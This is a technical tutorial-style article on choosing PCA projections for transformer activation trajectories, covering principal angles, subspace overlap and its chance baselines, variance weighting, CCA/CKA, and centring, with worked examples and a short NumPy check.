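# One Global Subspace or Many: Choosing a Projection for Neural Network Activation Trajectories

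## Activation trajectories and the subspaces fitted to them

A transformer language model, the kind of neural network behind current chatbots, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector, a list of numbers. A stack of layers revises these vectors one layer after another, and the model predicts the next token from the result. Researchers call the vectors at the intermediate stages activations. Because activations change from layer to layer and differ from token to token, researchers can treat them as points along a path, and the shape of the path gives clues to what the model computes. The path runs through a space of a thousand or more dimensions, too many to plot directly, so most studies project it onto a few directions chosen from the data. How the projected path looks depends a good deal on those directions, and on whether the same ones are used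 for the whole path.

### The residual stream and two kinds of path

Each transformer layer has two parts. The attention part consists of several heads, units that move information between token positions. The feed-forward part, or MLP, works on each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector at a position: each computes a new vector and adds it to the old one. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the running total, which they call the residual stream, as the channel through which all layers communicate. At token position $t$ after layer $\ell$ it is

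$$h_t^{(\ell)} = h_t^{(0)} + \text{everything that layers } 1,\dots,\ell \text{ have added at position } t,$$

where $h_t^{(0)}$ is the token's starting vector. What one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. The number of dimensions, $d$, is 1,024 in GPT-2 medium, an OpenAI model of 2019, and 4,096 in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

The activations for one text therefore form a grid, with layers along one side, token positions along the other, and a vector in each cell. An activation trajectory is an ordered walk through this grid.

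One common kind of trajectory follows a single token through the layers. In *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*, Sarfati, Liu and colleagues (2025) split Thoreau's *Walden* into 50-token chunks, ran thousands of them through GPT-2 medium and recorded the vector of each chunk's last token after each of the 24 layers, which gave a path of 24 points per chunk. They chose the last token because the model predicts the next one from it.

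The other kind of trajectory stays in one layer and follows the text from token to token. *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2026) takes the step from each token's vector to the next, $v_k = x_{k+1} - x_k$, and uses the angle between successive steps to measure how sharply the path bends. *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (2026) fits a straight line to the vectors of the preceding three words, extends it by one word and measures the distance between the predicted and actual vectors. This distance can be large when a word forces the reader to reparse the sentence. Some studies use both kinds of trajectory. For example, *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (2026) measures the turning from word to word and, for each word, from layer to layer.

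A trajectory across layers has some continuity because of the architecture, since each layer adds an update to the previous point. Along a text, each point starts from a new token's vector and receives information about earlier tokens only through attention, so any smoothness comes from what the model has learned or from the text itself.

We can compute lengths and angles like these in all $d$ dimensions, without projection. We need projection to draw the path or describe it with a few numbers.

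### Projection, PCA and explained variance

Picture a swarm of points in a room, all lying close to a tilted sheet of card. Three numbers locate each point, but two nearly suffice: drop each point perpendicularly onto the card and note where it lands. The dropping is projection. The card, extended without limit, is a subspace of rank $k = 2$ in a space of dimension $d = 3$. (A subspace strictly has to pass through the origin, so one first subtracts the mean of the points.)

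Principal component analysis, PCA, finds the card. It looks for the direction along which the points spread most, then for the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread, and so on. Suppose the variances along the three directions are 6, 3 and 1. The first two directions keep 9 of the 10 units, so the explained variance is 90%. In general, if $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ are the variances along the successive directions, $\mu$ is the mean and the columns of the $d \times k$ matrix $V$ are the first $k$ directions, then

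$$z = V^\top (x - \mu), \qquad \text{explained variance} = \frac{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_k}{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_d},$$

where $z$ holds the $k$ coordinates that remain of the point $x$.

A few directions can hold much of the variance in a language model's activations, but the share varies. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) collected residual-stream vectors from all tokens and layers of six models, scaled each vector to length 1, and found that 30 of roughly 5,000 directions held between 40% and 90% of the variance.

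A basis is a set of directions used to describe a subspace, and infinitely many bases span the same subspace. Two arrows drawn at right angles on the card, for example, are a basis for it. Turning both by 30 degrees within the card gives every point new coordinates but does not move the card. In general, replacing $V$ by $VQ$, with $Q$ any $k \times k$ rotation, leaves the projection $VV^\top$ unchanged.

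Comparing PCA directions one by one across layers can show rotations that did not happen. If two directions carry nearly equal variance, sampling noise determines which of them PCA ranks first. The first component at one layer may then be the second at the next, which looks like a 90-degree rotation even though the plane they span has not changed. The rotation chart of Sarfati and colleagues compares the first direction at one layer with the first at another, and so on up to the fourth, so it compares bases. Principal angles do not depend on the basis, so they can be used to compare the subspaces themselves.

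### One subspace for the path, or one for each part

A segment here is any part of the data that might get its own fit, such as a layer, a window of tokens, or a kind of prompt. The choice is between fitting one global subspace to all segments together and fitting a segment-specific subspace to each.

Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, used one global subspace. They recorded the last token's vector at two points in each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, ran a single PCA on the vectors from all 64 depths and drew the paths in the first two components. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) did much the same for three instruction-tuned models and obtained smooth curves with the points in order of depth. Points from early and late layers can be joined in one such curve only because they are plotted on the same axes. The shared axes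 also allow a single mapping to convert any point in the plane back into a full vector. Fernando and Guitchounts used this to move activations to chosen spots in the plane, put the corresponding full vectors into the model and watch where the path went next.

Speeds also become comparable, but the projection can understate them. A projected step is never longer than the real step, and it can be much shorter where the subspace fits the path badly. Fernando and Guitchounts measured speed in all 4,096 dimensions, which avoids this problem, and found the steepest acceleration in the last third of the model.

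Sarfati and colleagues instead computed a separate basis after each of the 24 layers. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) likewise fits PCA independently at four layers of a Gemma 3 model from Google. Because PCA maximises retained variance, a segment's own subspace keeps at least as much of that segment's variance, on the data used for fitting, as any other subspace of the same rank, including the global one. But the segments no longer share coordinates. The first coordinate at layer 12 and the first coordinate at layer 18 refer to different directions, and even their signs are arbitrary, since a direction and its reverse span the same line. A line drawn from a point plotted at one layer to a point plotted at the other therefore doesn't represent anything in the model. One can convert both points back into $d$ dimensions and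 compare them there, but the two projections have already discarded different parts of the activations.

### Four changes that go by the name of rotation

Whether a path needs more than one subspace depends on what changes along it, and the word "rotation" covers at least four different changes.

The mean of the token activations can move between layers while the directions in which they spread stay the same. In GPT-2 medium, Sarfati and colleagues found that the whole cluster of tokens moves away from the origin as depth increases, each token by a comparable amount. The effect of this drift on PCA depends on the centring. Subtracting each layer's own mean removes the drift, but subtracting one mean for all layers leaves it in as variance, so the leading component may reflect little besides depth. Sarfati and colleagues decomposed the raw positions without subtracting any mean. A leading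 direction obtained that way tends to point at the cluster's mean, so a sideways shift in the mean can look like a rotation of the subspace.

**Points move inside a fixed subspace.** *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) describes networks whose activations encode running estimates of several hidden factors behind a sequence, each in its own low-dimensional subspace. Each new token shifts the estimates, and the activation moves within those subspaces. One global subspace can contain such a path however sharply it bends, so curvature alone doesn't justify fitting separate subspaces.

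The subspace that holds the leading directions changes from layer to layer. Sarfati and colleagues kept only the 256 leading directions at each layer of GPT-2 medium, and this preserved most of the model's next-token distribution. The distance between the new distribution and the original was about a tenth of the distance between the distributions for unrelated inputs. The leading directions turned slightly from one layer to the next, and between the first layer and the last they turned so far that expressing even the leading ones took all 1,024 dimensions. If the same 256 directions had worked at every layer, three quarters of the space would have been unused.

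**The same information reappears in other directions.** An attention head reads from one token's stream through one matrix and writes into another token's stream through a different matrix, so the information need not keep its direction. Elhage and colleagues describe heads that copy each token's identity to the next position. The identity of "Barack" is encoded in the directions for the current token at its own position, and in the directions for the preceding token at the next position, where later heads read it. PCA may not detect this change, because two pieces of information could swap directions within a plane without moving the plane. Detecting re-encoding requires tracking a labelled piece of information rather than the shape of the activation cloud.

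*Representations in Motion* (Yang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) computes a factuality direction in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements, once with the model instructed to be honest and once with it instructed to lie. The two directions are roughly parallel in the layers where true and false statements first separate, orthogonal deeper in the model, and nearly opposite by the late layers. The paper calls this rotation, but it is a rotation between two prompts at the same layer, which is easy to confuse with a rotation between one layer's subspace and the next. Exactly opposite directions span the same line, so fitting a separate one-dimensional subspace to the lying prompts would gain almost nothing in the late layers, where true and false have only switched ends. It would gain most where the two directions are orthogonal.

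### Three meanings of "relevant"

A projection is meant to keep the relevant directions, and PCA keeps those with the highest variance. But variance can be high for uninteresting reasons, such as differences in vector length. To check for this, *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* correlates the first component at layer 12 with vector length, then repeats the PCA with every vector scaled to the same length.

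Relevance can also mean that a linear probe, a simple classifier, can predict a label from a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates. Yang and colleagues trained a probe at each layer to tell true statements from false ones and tested it on held-out statements. High accuracy shows that the label can be read from the activations, possibly along a direction with very little variance, but not that the model uses that information.

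The most demanding sense is that the model uses the subspace, and establishing this takes either an intervention or an analysis of the weights. *Talking Heads* finds that layers write features into low-rank subspaces that later layers read from, including a three-dimensional one in GPT-2. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a subspace for concepts in the middle to late layers. It applies causal mediation analysis, which tests whether an effect passes through a given internal component, and concludes that the model relies on the subspace. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) uses no activations and instead runs a PCA-like decomposition on the matrices through which the heads read and write. A readout subspace is formed by the directions from which a later layer, a probe or the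 output takes its information, and these need not be the directions with the highest variance.

Directions with a large effect on a model's output can hold little of the variance. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* splits the vector for a concept in Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, into a combination of a few directions, selected for their average effect on the words the model produces now or later, and a remainder. The selected part held a median of 6–7% of the concept vector's variance. In one experiment, the model silently picked an item from a category, such as sports, and then named it. Swapping the chosen item for another along the selected part brought the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for a swap of equal size along the remainder.

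The gap is striking, but these directions were chosen for their effect on output words, so they should be good at changing an output word. The model still wrote fluently with this part of its activations suppressed, so the remaining variance also contributes to its output. The selected directions also don't form a subspace in the sense used here, because only sparse combinations with non-negative weights count. Still, a PCA that discards the last 10% of the variance could discard most of what determines the answer.

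To show that a model uses a subspace, an intervention has to change only the component inside that subspace. Yang and colleagues instead copied the outputs of a few attention heads from lying runs into honest runs. The answers shifted toward lying, and the factuality direction also rotated. They infer that the two effects have a common cause, but do not claim that the rotation produces the lie.

### Why angles between layers mean something

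All of this assumes that a direction at layer 5 can be compared with a direction at layer 20. In the residual stream it can, because every layer adds to the same vector. If layers 6 to 20 added nothing, the vector at layer 20 would equal the vector at layer 5 in every coordinate. The axes are arbitrary in theory. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. But this applies the same rotation to every layer, so the angles between directions at different layers stay the same.

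The hidden units of different feed-forward layers do not share a coordinate system. Each layer multiplies the residual stream by its own input matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by an output matrix to return to the stream. The hidden units typically number four times the stream's dimensions. Shuffling the hidden units of layer 5, along with the matching rows and columns of its two matrices, would not change what the model computes. But it can change the angle between a direction among those units and a direction among the units of layer 6, so that angle is not meaningful. The two directions can be compared only after each layer's output matrix has mapped its direction back into the stream.

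The axes of the residual stream are not arbitrary in trained models. *privileged bases in the transformer residual stream* tentatively attributes this to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales its updates separately for each coordinate. Angles remain valid, but a few coordinates with unusually large values can dominate a PCA. Each layer also normalises the vector before using it, so a difference in length between two layers may affect the model's computation less than it affects a variance calculation.

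Even layers that share the same axes may represent the same information in different directions. The logit lens applies the model's final output matrix directly to intermediate activations, which assumes that information lies in the same directions at every depth. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares it with a lens that corrects for changes of direction between layers. The two agree closely in the last several layers but diverge in earlier ones, where the corrected lens still recovers interpretable words and the logit lens often does not.

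## Measuring how far apart two subspaces are

A single angle describes how two lines through the origin lie relative to each other. Two planes, or two subspaces of rank 40, can share some directions and differ in others, so one angle isn't enough to describe them. Camille Jordan showed in 1875 that $k$ angles, called principal angles, fully determine the relative position of two subspaces of rank $k$.

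### Computing the angles

The angle $\theta_1$ is the smallest angle between a unit vector in one subspace and a unit vector in the other. The next angle, $\theta_2$, is the smallest angle between two such vectors that are perpendicular to the ones already chosen. The process repeats and ends after $k$ rounds, when no vectors are left to choose.

Nobody has to search for these pairs. Björck and Golub (1973), in *Numerical methods for computing angles between linear subspaces*, get the angles from a singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard way of splitting a matrix into two rotations and a set of non-negative scale factors. Let the columns of the $d \times k$ matrices $A$ and $B$ be orthonormal bases of the two subspaces, meaning that the columns have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. Each entry of $A^\top B$ is then the cosine of the angle between one column of $A$ and one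 column of $B$, and

$$A^\top B = U \Sigma W^\top, \qquad \cos\theta_i = \sigma_i ,$$

where $\sigma_1 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_k$ are the scale factors on the diagonal of $\Sigma$. The matrices $U$ and $W$ turn each basis inside its own subspace until every direction in one is perpendicular to all directions in the other except its partner. A different starting basis changes $U$ and $W$ but not the $\sigma_i$.

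For an example in three dimensions, let $A$ be the floor, spanned by $e_1$ and $e_2$. Let $B$ be a plane hinged to the floor along $e_1$ and tilted, spanned by $e_1$ and $0.5\,e_2 + 0.87\,e_3$. Then

$$A^\top B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix},$$

so the cosines are 1 and 0.5 and the principal angles are 0 and 60 degrees. If we describe the floor by its diagonals instead, $(e_1+e_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(e_1-e_2)/\sqrt2$, the matrix becomes

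$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.71 & 0.35 \\ 0.71 & -0.35 \end{pmatrix},$$

which looks quite different but has the same singular values, 1 and 0.5.

PCA directions are already orthonormal, so they can go straight into the formula, but probe weights and regression coefficients usually need to be orthonormalised first. *Transformers learn factored representations* does this to its regression coefficients before comparing them, because their arbitrary scaling and skew would otherwise affect the measured angles.

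Rounding can also turn small angles into zero, because the cosine is nearly flat there. In 32-bit arithmetic, the smallest nonzero angle a cosine can represent is about 0.02 degrees, which is harmless. In bfloat16, the 16-bit format in which many people store and run language models, it is about 5 degrees. Björck and Golub also compute sines, which are accurate for small angles, and the SciPy function `subspace_angles` combines the two. Converting the activations to 32 bits before fitting the bases avoids most of the error.

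### Reducing $k$ angles to one number

A list of 40 angles for every pair of layers is hard to read, so most studies report a summary. There are four common ones: the smallest angle, the largest angle, the mean cosine, and the mean squared cosine, which is the overlap:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\cos^2\theta_i = \frac{1}{k}\,\lVert A^\top B\rVert_F^2 .$$

The right-hand side is the sum of the squared entries of $A^\top B$ divided by $k$, so computing it doesn't require an SVD. For the two planes this gives $(1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625$. The overlap is the share of squared length that a basis vector of $A$ keeps, on average, when projected onto $B$.

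The four summaries can disagree sharply. The following values are for subspaces of rank 40 in 4,096 dimensions.

| Relation between the two subspaces | Smallest angle | Largest angle | Mean cosine | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 directions shared, one perpendicular | 0° | 90° | 0.975 | 0.975 |
| 20 directions shared, 20 perpendicular | 0° | 90° | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All 40 directions turned by 45° | 45° | 45° | 0.71 | 0.50 |
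| Random orientation | about 79° | nearly 90° | 0.08 | 0.01 |

The smallest principal angle shows only whether the subspaces have some direction in common. The largest shows only whether some direction of one is missing from the other, and one missing direction out of 40 is enough to raise it to 90 degrees. The largest angle therefore suits a worst-case guarantee but describes the typical case poorly.

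The overlap averages over all directions, so the two middle rows have the same overlap even though they need subspaces of different rank to fit them. When the subspaces share 20 directions, a single subspace of rank 60 contains both, but when every direction has turned by 45 degrees, a subspace containing both needs rank 80. Plotting all $k$ angles distinguishes the two cases, and is worth doing for at least a few pairs of segments before relying on a summary.

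Names and normalisations vary between papers. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) uses the sum of squared cosines without dividing by $k$, so its measure runs from 0 to $k$. It also lists variants that take the square root, with or without the division. A normalised score of 0.5 may therefore mean an overlap of 0.5 or, if the paper takes a square root, 0.25. When the ranks differ, *Transformers learn factored representations* divides by the smaller one, so a score of 1 means the smaller subspace lies entirely inside the larger.

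The same paper also compares the number of dimensions needed for several subspaces together with the sum of the numbers needed for each one separately. If the two are about equal, it treats this as evidence that the subspaces are orthogonal. This is weaker evidence than an angle, because two lines 10 degrees apart span a plane just as two perpendicular lines do. The paper counts the dimensions needed for 95% of the variance, so strong overlap does lower the joint count, but moderate overlap may not.

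### How much overlap chance produces

An overlap of 0.625 is slightly less than chance for two planes in three dimensions, though it sounds like moderate agreement. Two such planes always meet in a line, so one of the cosines is always 1. The square of the other averages 1/3 over random orientations, so the chance overlap is $(1 + 1/3)/2 = 2/3$. The planes in the example are tilted by 60 degrees, which is the median for random pairs.

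The general rule follows from symmetry. A randomly oriented subspace of rank $k$ favours no direction, so on average it keeps a share $k/d$ of any vector's squared length. This holds for each basis vector of $A$, and therefore for their average:

$$\text{chance overlap} = \frac{k}{d}.$$

For $k = 40$ and $d = 4096$, the chance overlap is about 0.01. If the ranks differ and the overlap is normalized by the smaller one, the chance overlap is the larger rank divided by $d$.

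The spread around this mean is tiny in high dimensions. Yamagiwa and colleagues derive a normal approximation for their kernel, and dividing the kernel by $k$ gives a standard deviation of roughly $\sqrt2\,(1 - k/d)/d$, or 0.0003 in the example. An overlap of 0.05 would be more than 100 standard deviations above chance, even though the two subspaces would have very little in common. Statistical significance against random orientation is therefore almost no evidence here that two segments can share a projection.

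The mean cosine has a much higher chance level. Cosines lie between 0 and 1, so squaring makes them smaller, and small ones shrink most. Aubrun (2021), in *Principal angles between random subspaces and polynomials in two free projections*, derives the distribution of the angles between random subspaces of high dimension. For equal ranks, writing $\alpha = k/d \le 1/2$, the density of the angles is

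$$p(\theta) = \frac{\sqrt{4\alpha(1-\alpha) - \cos^2\theta}}{\pi\alpha\,\sin\theta}$$

wherever the expression under the root is positive. Multiplying by $\cos\theta$ and integrating gives a formula for the chance level of the mean cosine:

$$\text{chance mean cosine} = \frac{\sin\psi - \psi\cos\psi}{\pi\alpha}, \qquad \cos\psi = 1 - 2\alpha ,$$

with $\psi$ in radians. The smallest angle to expect is 90 degrees minus $\psi$.

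| Rank as a share of $d$ | Example | Chance overlap | Chance mean cosine | Smallest angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 of 4,096 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 79° |
| 15% | 614 of 4,096 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 44° |
| 25% | 256 of 1,024 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 30° |
| 50% | 2,048 of 4,096 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0° |

When each subspace keeps 50% of the dimensions, the angles between random subspaces spread evenly between 0 and 90 degrees. Aubrun found this surprising and could not locate it in earlier work. The mean cosine is then $2/\pi$, or about 0.64, so getting that value between two layers is no evidence that their subspaces are related. The mathematics behind the density is older than its statement in terms of angles. *Generic MANOVA limit theorems for products of projections* (2023) credits Wachter, in 1980, with linking the squared cosines of random subspaces to a well-studied family of random matrices.

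The formulas hold in the limit of large $d$, and a few lines of Python can check them for any $k$ and $d$. Aubrun notes that the span of $k$ independent Gaussian vectors is a uniformly random subspace.

```python
import numpy as np
d, k = 4096, 40
rng = np.random.default_rng(0)
A = np.linalg.qr(rng.standard_normal((d, k)))[0]
B = np.linalg.qr(rng.standard_normal((d, k)))[0]
c = np.linalg.svd(A.T @ B, compute_uv=False)
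print(c.mean(), (c**2).mean())  # expect about 0.084 and 0.0098
```

But uniformly random orientation is a weak baseline for activations, because activations don't fill their space evenly. Suppose all segments of a trajectory stay within the same 100 of the 4,096 dimensions and spread evenly there. Two random rank-40 subspaces within those 100 dimensions overlap by $40/100 = 0.4$ on average, compared with 0.01 in the full space. An observed overlap of 0.3 would then be about thirty times the uniform chance level but below the chance level within those 100 dimensions.

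One way to get a more demanding baseline is to draw the random vectors from a Gaussian with the covariance of the pooled activations, instead of an isotropic one, and orthonormalise them as before. Another is to use an untrained network. *Transformers learn factored representations* compares the subspaces for five hidden factors in a small transformer with a 120-dimensional residual stream. Two uniformly random planes in that space have an expected overlap of 0.017, but the factor subspaces overlapped substantially before any training. The paper therefore plots the overlaps against a 90% band from randomly initialised models. During training, the overlap of each of the ten pairs fell well below its starting value, but only in the first two principal components, the number of dimensions each factor needs.

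Yamagiwa and colleagues similarly advise caution with significance tests built on their own formula. They compared the subspaces that attention heads read from and write to in GPT-2 small, and even the kind of pairing closest to chance had a visibly different spread from the theoretical one.

### Weighting directions by their variance

The overlap treats all $k$ directions as equally important. PCA directions rarely are: the first may hold a hundred times the variance of the fortieth. If the question is how much of a segment's activity would survive projection onto another segment's subspace, it makes sense to measure that directly. Let $C_B$ be the covariance matrix of segment B's activations. The variance-weighted overlap is

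$$\frac{\operatorname{tr}(A^\top C_B A)}{\operatorname{tr}(B^\top C_B B)},$$

that is, the variance of segment B that A's basis captures, divided by the variance that B's own basis captures. It cannot exceed 1 on the data used for fitting, because PCA picks the best basis of its rank.

In the earlier example of the floor and the tilted plane, if segment B varies only within its plane, with variance 9 along the shared line $e_1$ and 1 along the tilted direction, the floor captures $9 + 0.25 \times 1 = 9.25$ of the 10 units of variance, a weighted overlap of 0.925. If the two variances are swapped, the floor captures $1 + 0.25 \times 9 = 3.25$ units, a weighted overlap of 0.325. In both cases the angles are 0 and 60 degrees and the plain overlap is 0.625.

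The measure also depends on which segment supplies the basis. If the segment that supplied the floor varies mostly along $e_2$, segment B's plane can be a bad projection for it even when the floor is a good projection for B. So one should report the measure in both directions.

This measure has a precedent in neuroscience. Elsayed, Lara and colleagues (2016), in *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex*, recorded 127 neurons in one monkey and 98 in another while the animals prepared to reach and then reached. They fitted ten principal components to 300 milliseconds of preparation and ten to 300 milliseconds of movement. Their alignment index is the preparatory variance that the movement components capture, divided by the amount that the preparatory components capture.

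The index was close to zero in both monkeys, although the two periods were only a few hundred milliseconds apart and most neurons were active in both. As a baseline, the team drew 10,000 random subspaces according to the covariance of the recordings over the whole task. The measured index was lower than this baseline, so the two subspaces were further apart than random subspaces drawn from the region the activity occupied. Comparing them with uniformly oriented subspaces could not have supported that conclusion. *Optimal anticipatory control as a theory of motor preparation* later found the same pattern in recordings from two other monkeys and in a model of the underlying circuit.

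Elsayed and colleagues used two preprocessing steps that carry over to language models. At each moment, they subtracted the average over all reach directions so that a drift in the mean would not be mistaken for a change of subspace. They also scaled down the most active neurons, which would otherwise have dominated the PCA, as a few very large coordinates can in a residual stream.

A uniformly random basis captures a share $k/d$ of segment B's total variance, so the chance level of the weighted overlap is $k/d$ divided by the share of variance that B's own subspace explains. If 40 directions explain 80% of the variance, the chance level is about 0.012 instead of 0.010. As with the plain overlap, a baseline matched to the data's covariance will be higher, often much higher.

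Weighting suits questions about retained variance, but it can mislead when directions of small magnitude matter. The Composition Score, an older measure of how strongly one attention head feeds another, gives more weight to the directions in which the heads' weight matrices are large. Yamagiwa and colleagues compared it with their unweighted kernel in GPT-2 small, where earlier work had identified the heads that help complete sentences with the right name. The kernel averaged 0.395 at picking out those heads and the Composition Score 0.265, where 1 is perfect. The kernel did better for all three kinds of connection they tested, although three other similarity measures beat both for one of them. These comparisons were between weight matrices, not activation clouds, but they show that discarding magnitudes can reveal a functional relationship.

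### Comparing components one by one

Matching components by rank can produce large false rotations when variances are nearly equal. If two directions have variances of 3.0 and 2.9, and the next segment differs only in a covariance of 0.05 between them, the leading component turns by $\tfrac12\arctan(2 \times 0.05/0.1)$, or 22.5 degrees. With variances of 3.0 and 1.0, the same covariance turns it by 1.4 degrees. In both cases the plane containing the two directions stays the same, so both principal angles are zero.

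Comparing components one by one understates the similarity of two subspaces more as the rank grows. Suppose two segments occupy the same ten-dimensional subspace with equal variance in every direction, so that sampling noise alone determines the components. The $i$-th components of the two segments then have an average absolute cosine of about 0.26 (about 75 degrees), even though the overlap between the subspaces is 1.

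Principal angles remove this problem for directions well inside the subspace, but not for those near the rank cutoff. If directions 40 and 41 hold almost the same variance, which of them falls in a rank-40 subspace depends on noise. Swapping them lowers the overlap by 1/40, or 0.025, and raises the largest angle to 90 degrees. The variance-weighted overlap barely changes because the two directions capture nearly the same variance. It helps to choose $k$ at a clear drop in variance, if there is one, and to compare any angle between segments with the split-half angle within a segment.

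### Directions that reverse

Principal angles range from 0 to 90 degrees, so they cannot show that a direction has reversed. Two opposite vectors are 180 degrees apart, but the principal angle between their lines is 0. For example, the factuality direction in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct nearly reverses in late layers when the prompt tells the model to lie, but it hardly moves when measured by principal angle.

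That is the correct answer for choosing a projection, but it is not enough for interpreting the projected values. A probe trained on honest prompts would classify true statements as false. In higher dimensions, a cloud of points can also flip or rotate by any amount within its plane while all principal angles stay at zero.

To detect such a reversal, we need signed cosines between directions with a meaningful sign, such as the mean activation for true statements minus the mean activation for false ones. PCA components are unsuitable because their signs are arbitrary.

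### Why high CCA and CKA scores do not justify a shared projection

Much of the literature compares layers with canonical correlation analysis (CCA) or centered kernel alignment (CKA). Both start from the same inputs at two layers. Let $X$ and $Y$ be matrices with one row per input and one column per activation coordinate, with the column means subtracted. CCA looks for a weighted sum of $X$'s columns and a weighted sum of $Y$'s columns that correlate as strongly as possible across inputs, then for the next such pair, and so on. The linear version of CKA is

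$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}.$$

Björck and Golub point out that canonical correlations are cosines of principal angles. These angles are between subspaces of a space with one dimension per input, but they can be confused with the angles that matter for a projection, which are in activation space, with one dimension per coordinate of the residual stream. In the decomposition $X = U\Sigma V^\top$, $V$ holds the directions in activation space, and $U$ describes how the inputs are arranged along them. CCA compares $U$ at one layer with $U$ at the other, whereas a shared projection depends on $V$.

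Rotating one layer's activations changes $V$ but not $U$, so neither CCA nor CKA changes. Suppose each input has activations $(x, y, 0, 0)$ at one layer and $(0, 0, x, y)$ at the next. CCA and CKA both equal 1, but the overlap of the two planes is 0, and projecting the second layer onto the first layer's plane sends every input to the origin. If the second layer instead has activations $(x', y', 0, 0)$, with values unrelated to the first, CCA and CKA are close to 0 over many inputs, but the overlap is 1 because the same plane contains both layers' activations. The monkeys' motor cortex resembles the first example. Preparation and movement occupied nearly orthogonal subspaces, but Elsayed and colleagues could account for the transition from one to the other with a simple linear map.

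Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, apply both measures to Llama-2-7B-Chat, using the last token's activation at every layer. Across several datasets, the average CKA between a layer and its neighbours dips between layers 8 and 14 and changes little after layer 15. To find which components cause the dips, they ran CCA on the leading principal components of neighbouring layers. They chose CCA partly because the largest eigenvalues were nearly identical, which makes individual components hard to follow from layer to layer.

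On one dataset, the correlation for the top component stayed close to 1 throughout. The correlation for the top three components dropped sharply at layers 4 and 12, while the top ten showed no such pattern. Liu and colleagues conclude that the second and third components account for most of the shift.

The CCA used each input's score on the top component, not the component's direction. The stable top component therefore orders the inputs in much the same way at neighbouring layers, but its direction could still change at every layer.

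The drops in the top three could also occur without any change in what the activations encode. If a component falls from third to fourth place in variance, its scores leave the top three but remain in the top ten, which would produce the observed pattern. Near-equal eigenvalues make such exchanges likely. On another dataset, Alpaca, the rank correlation with the CKA curve was only 0.41 for the top three components but 0.79 for the top four.

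In the same model, the layers where CKA dipped were also the ones that fine-tuning altered most, with rank correlations of around −0.85 between CKA and the amount of change on five datasets. Liu and colleagues also removed leading components from the activations at layer 12 while the model answered multiple-choice questions. Removing the top component preserved the meaning of 87% of the answers and mostly changed their wording or format. Removing the top three, in the example they show, made the model reason through each option instead of stating a conclusion. The same removal at layer 6 or layer 20 did not affect the final answers. This intervention acts on directions in activation space, so it shows that the leading three-dimensional subspace matters at layer 12. It does not show whether layer 11 or layer 13 has the same subspace.

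The decomposition that Liu and colleagues already compute at every layer is enough to measure how far apart two layers' subspaces are. If we keep only the leading columns of $V_{11}$ and $V_{12}$, the singular values of $V_{11}^\top V_{12}$ are the cosines of the principal angles between the two subspaces.

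## Fitting one projection to the whole trajectory

Principal angles compare two layers at a time, so they don't show directly how well one subspace would serve all 32 layers of a model. The simplest way to find out is to fit one subspace to all of them and measure how much of each layer it keeps.

The global projection comes from a single PCA on the whole trajectory. One takes the same number of activation vectors from each segment, stacks them as the rows of one matrix, subtracts a mean, rescales if the vectors' magnitudes differ much between segments, and computes the $d \times d$ covariance matrix. Its $k$ leading eigenvectors, the directions of greatest variance, form the global basis. One can add up the covariance matrix a segment at a time, so memory is rarely a problem. For Llama 3.1 8B, the matrix takes 67 megabytes in 32-bit numbers, however many vectors go into it.

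The user still has to choose the mean, the scale and the rank, and the leading components can change completely with the first two.

### Centring

Suppose there are $S$ segments of equal size, with means $\mu_s$ and covariances $C_s$, and let $\mu$ be the mean of everything. Each deviation from the overall mean splits into two parts, $x - \mu = (x - \mu_s) + (\mu_s - \mu)$. When we square and average, the cross terms vanish, because $x - \mu_s$ averages to zero within its segment. What remains is

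$$C_{\text{pooled}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{S}\sum_s C_s}_{\text{within segments}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{S}\sum_s (\mu_s - \mu)(\mu_s - \mu)^\top}_{\text{between segments}} .$$

When segments differ in size, each term's weight is proportional to the number of vectors in its segment. PCA works only on the sum, so a leading component can come from either part.

The between-segment part is easily the larger. Suppose the mean moves in a straight line through 32 layers, and each step is only a fifth of the typical distance between a token and its layer's mean. If the within-layer variance is 1, the variance of the means is $0.2^2 \times (32^2 - 1)/12 = 3.4$. The direction of that line then accounts for at least 77% of the pooled variance, and a point's position along it mostly reflects which layer the point came from.

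Layer means that follow a random walk also look low-dimensional in a PCA plot. If the 31 steps between layers are equal in length and mutually perpendicular, the means span 31 dimensions. Yet their first two principal components explain 61% and 15% of the variance, and plotting one against the other gives a smooth arc with the layers in order. The smooth, depth-ordered curves in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* are therefore, on their own, only weak evidence that a model follows a low-dimensional path.

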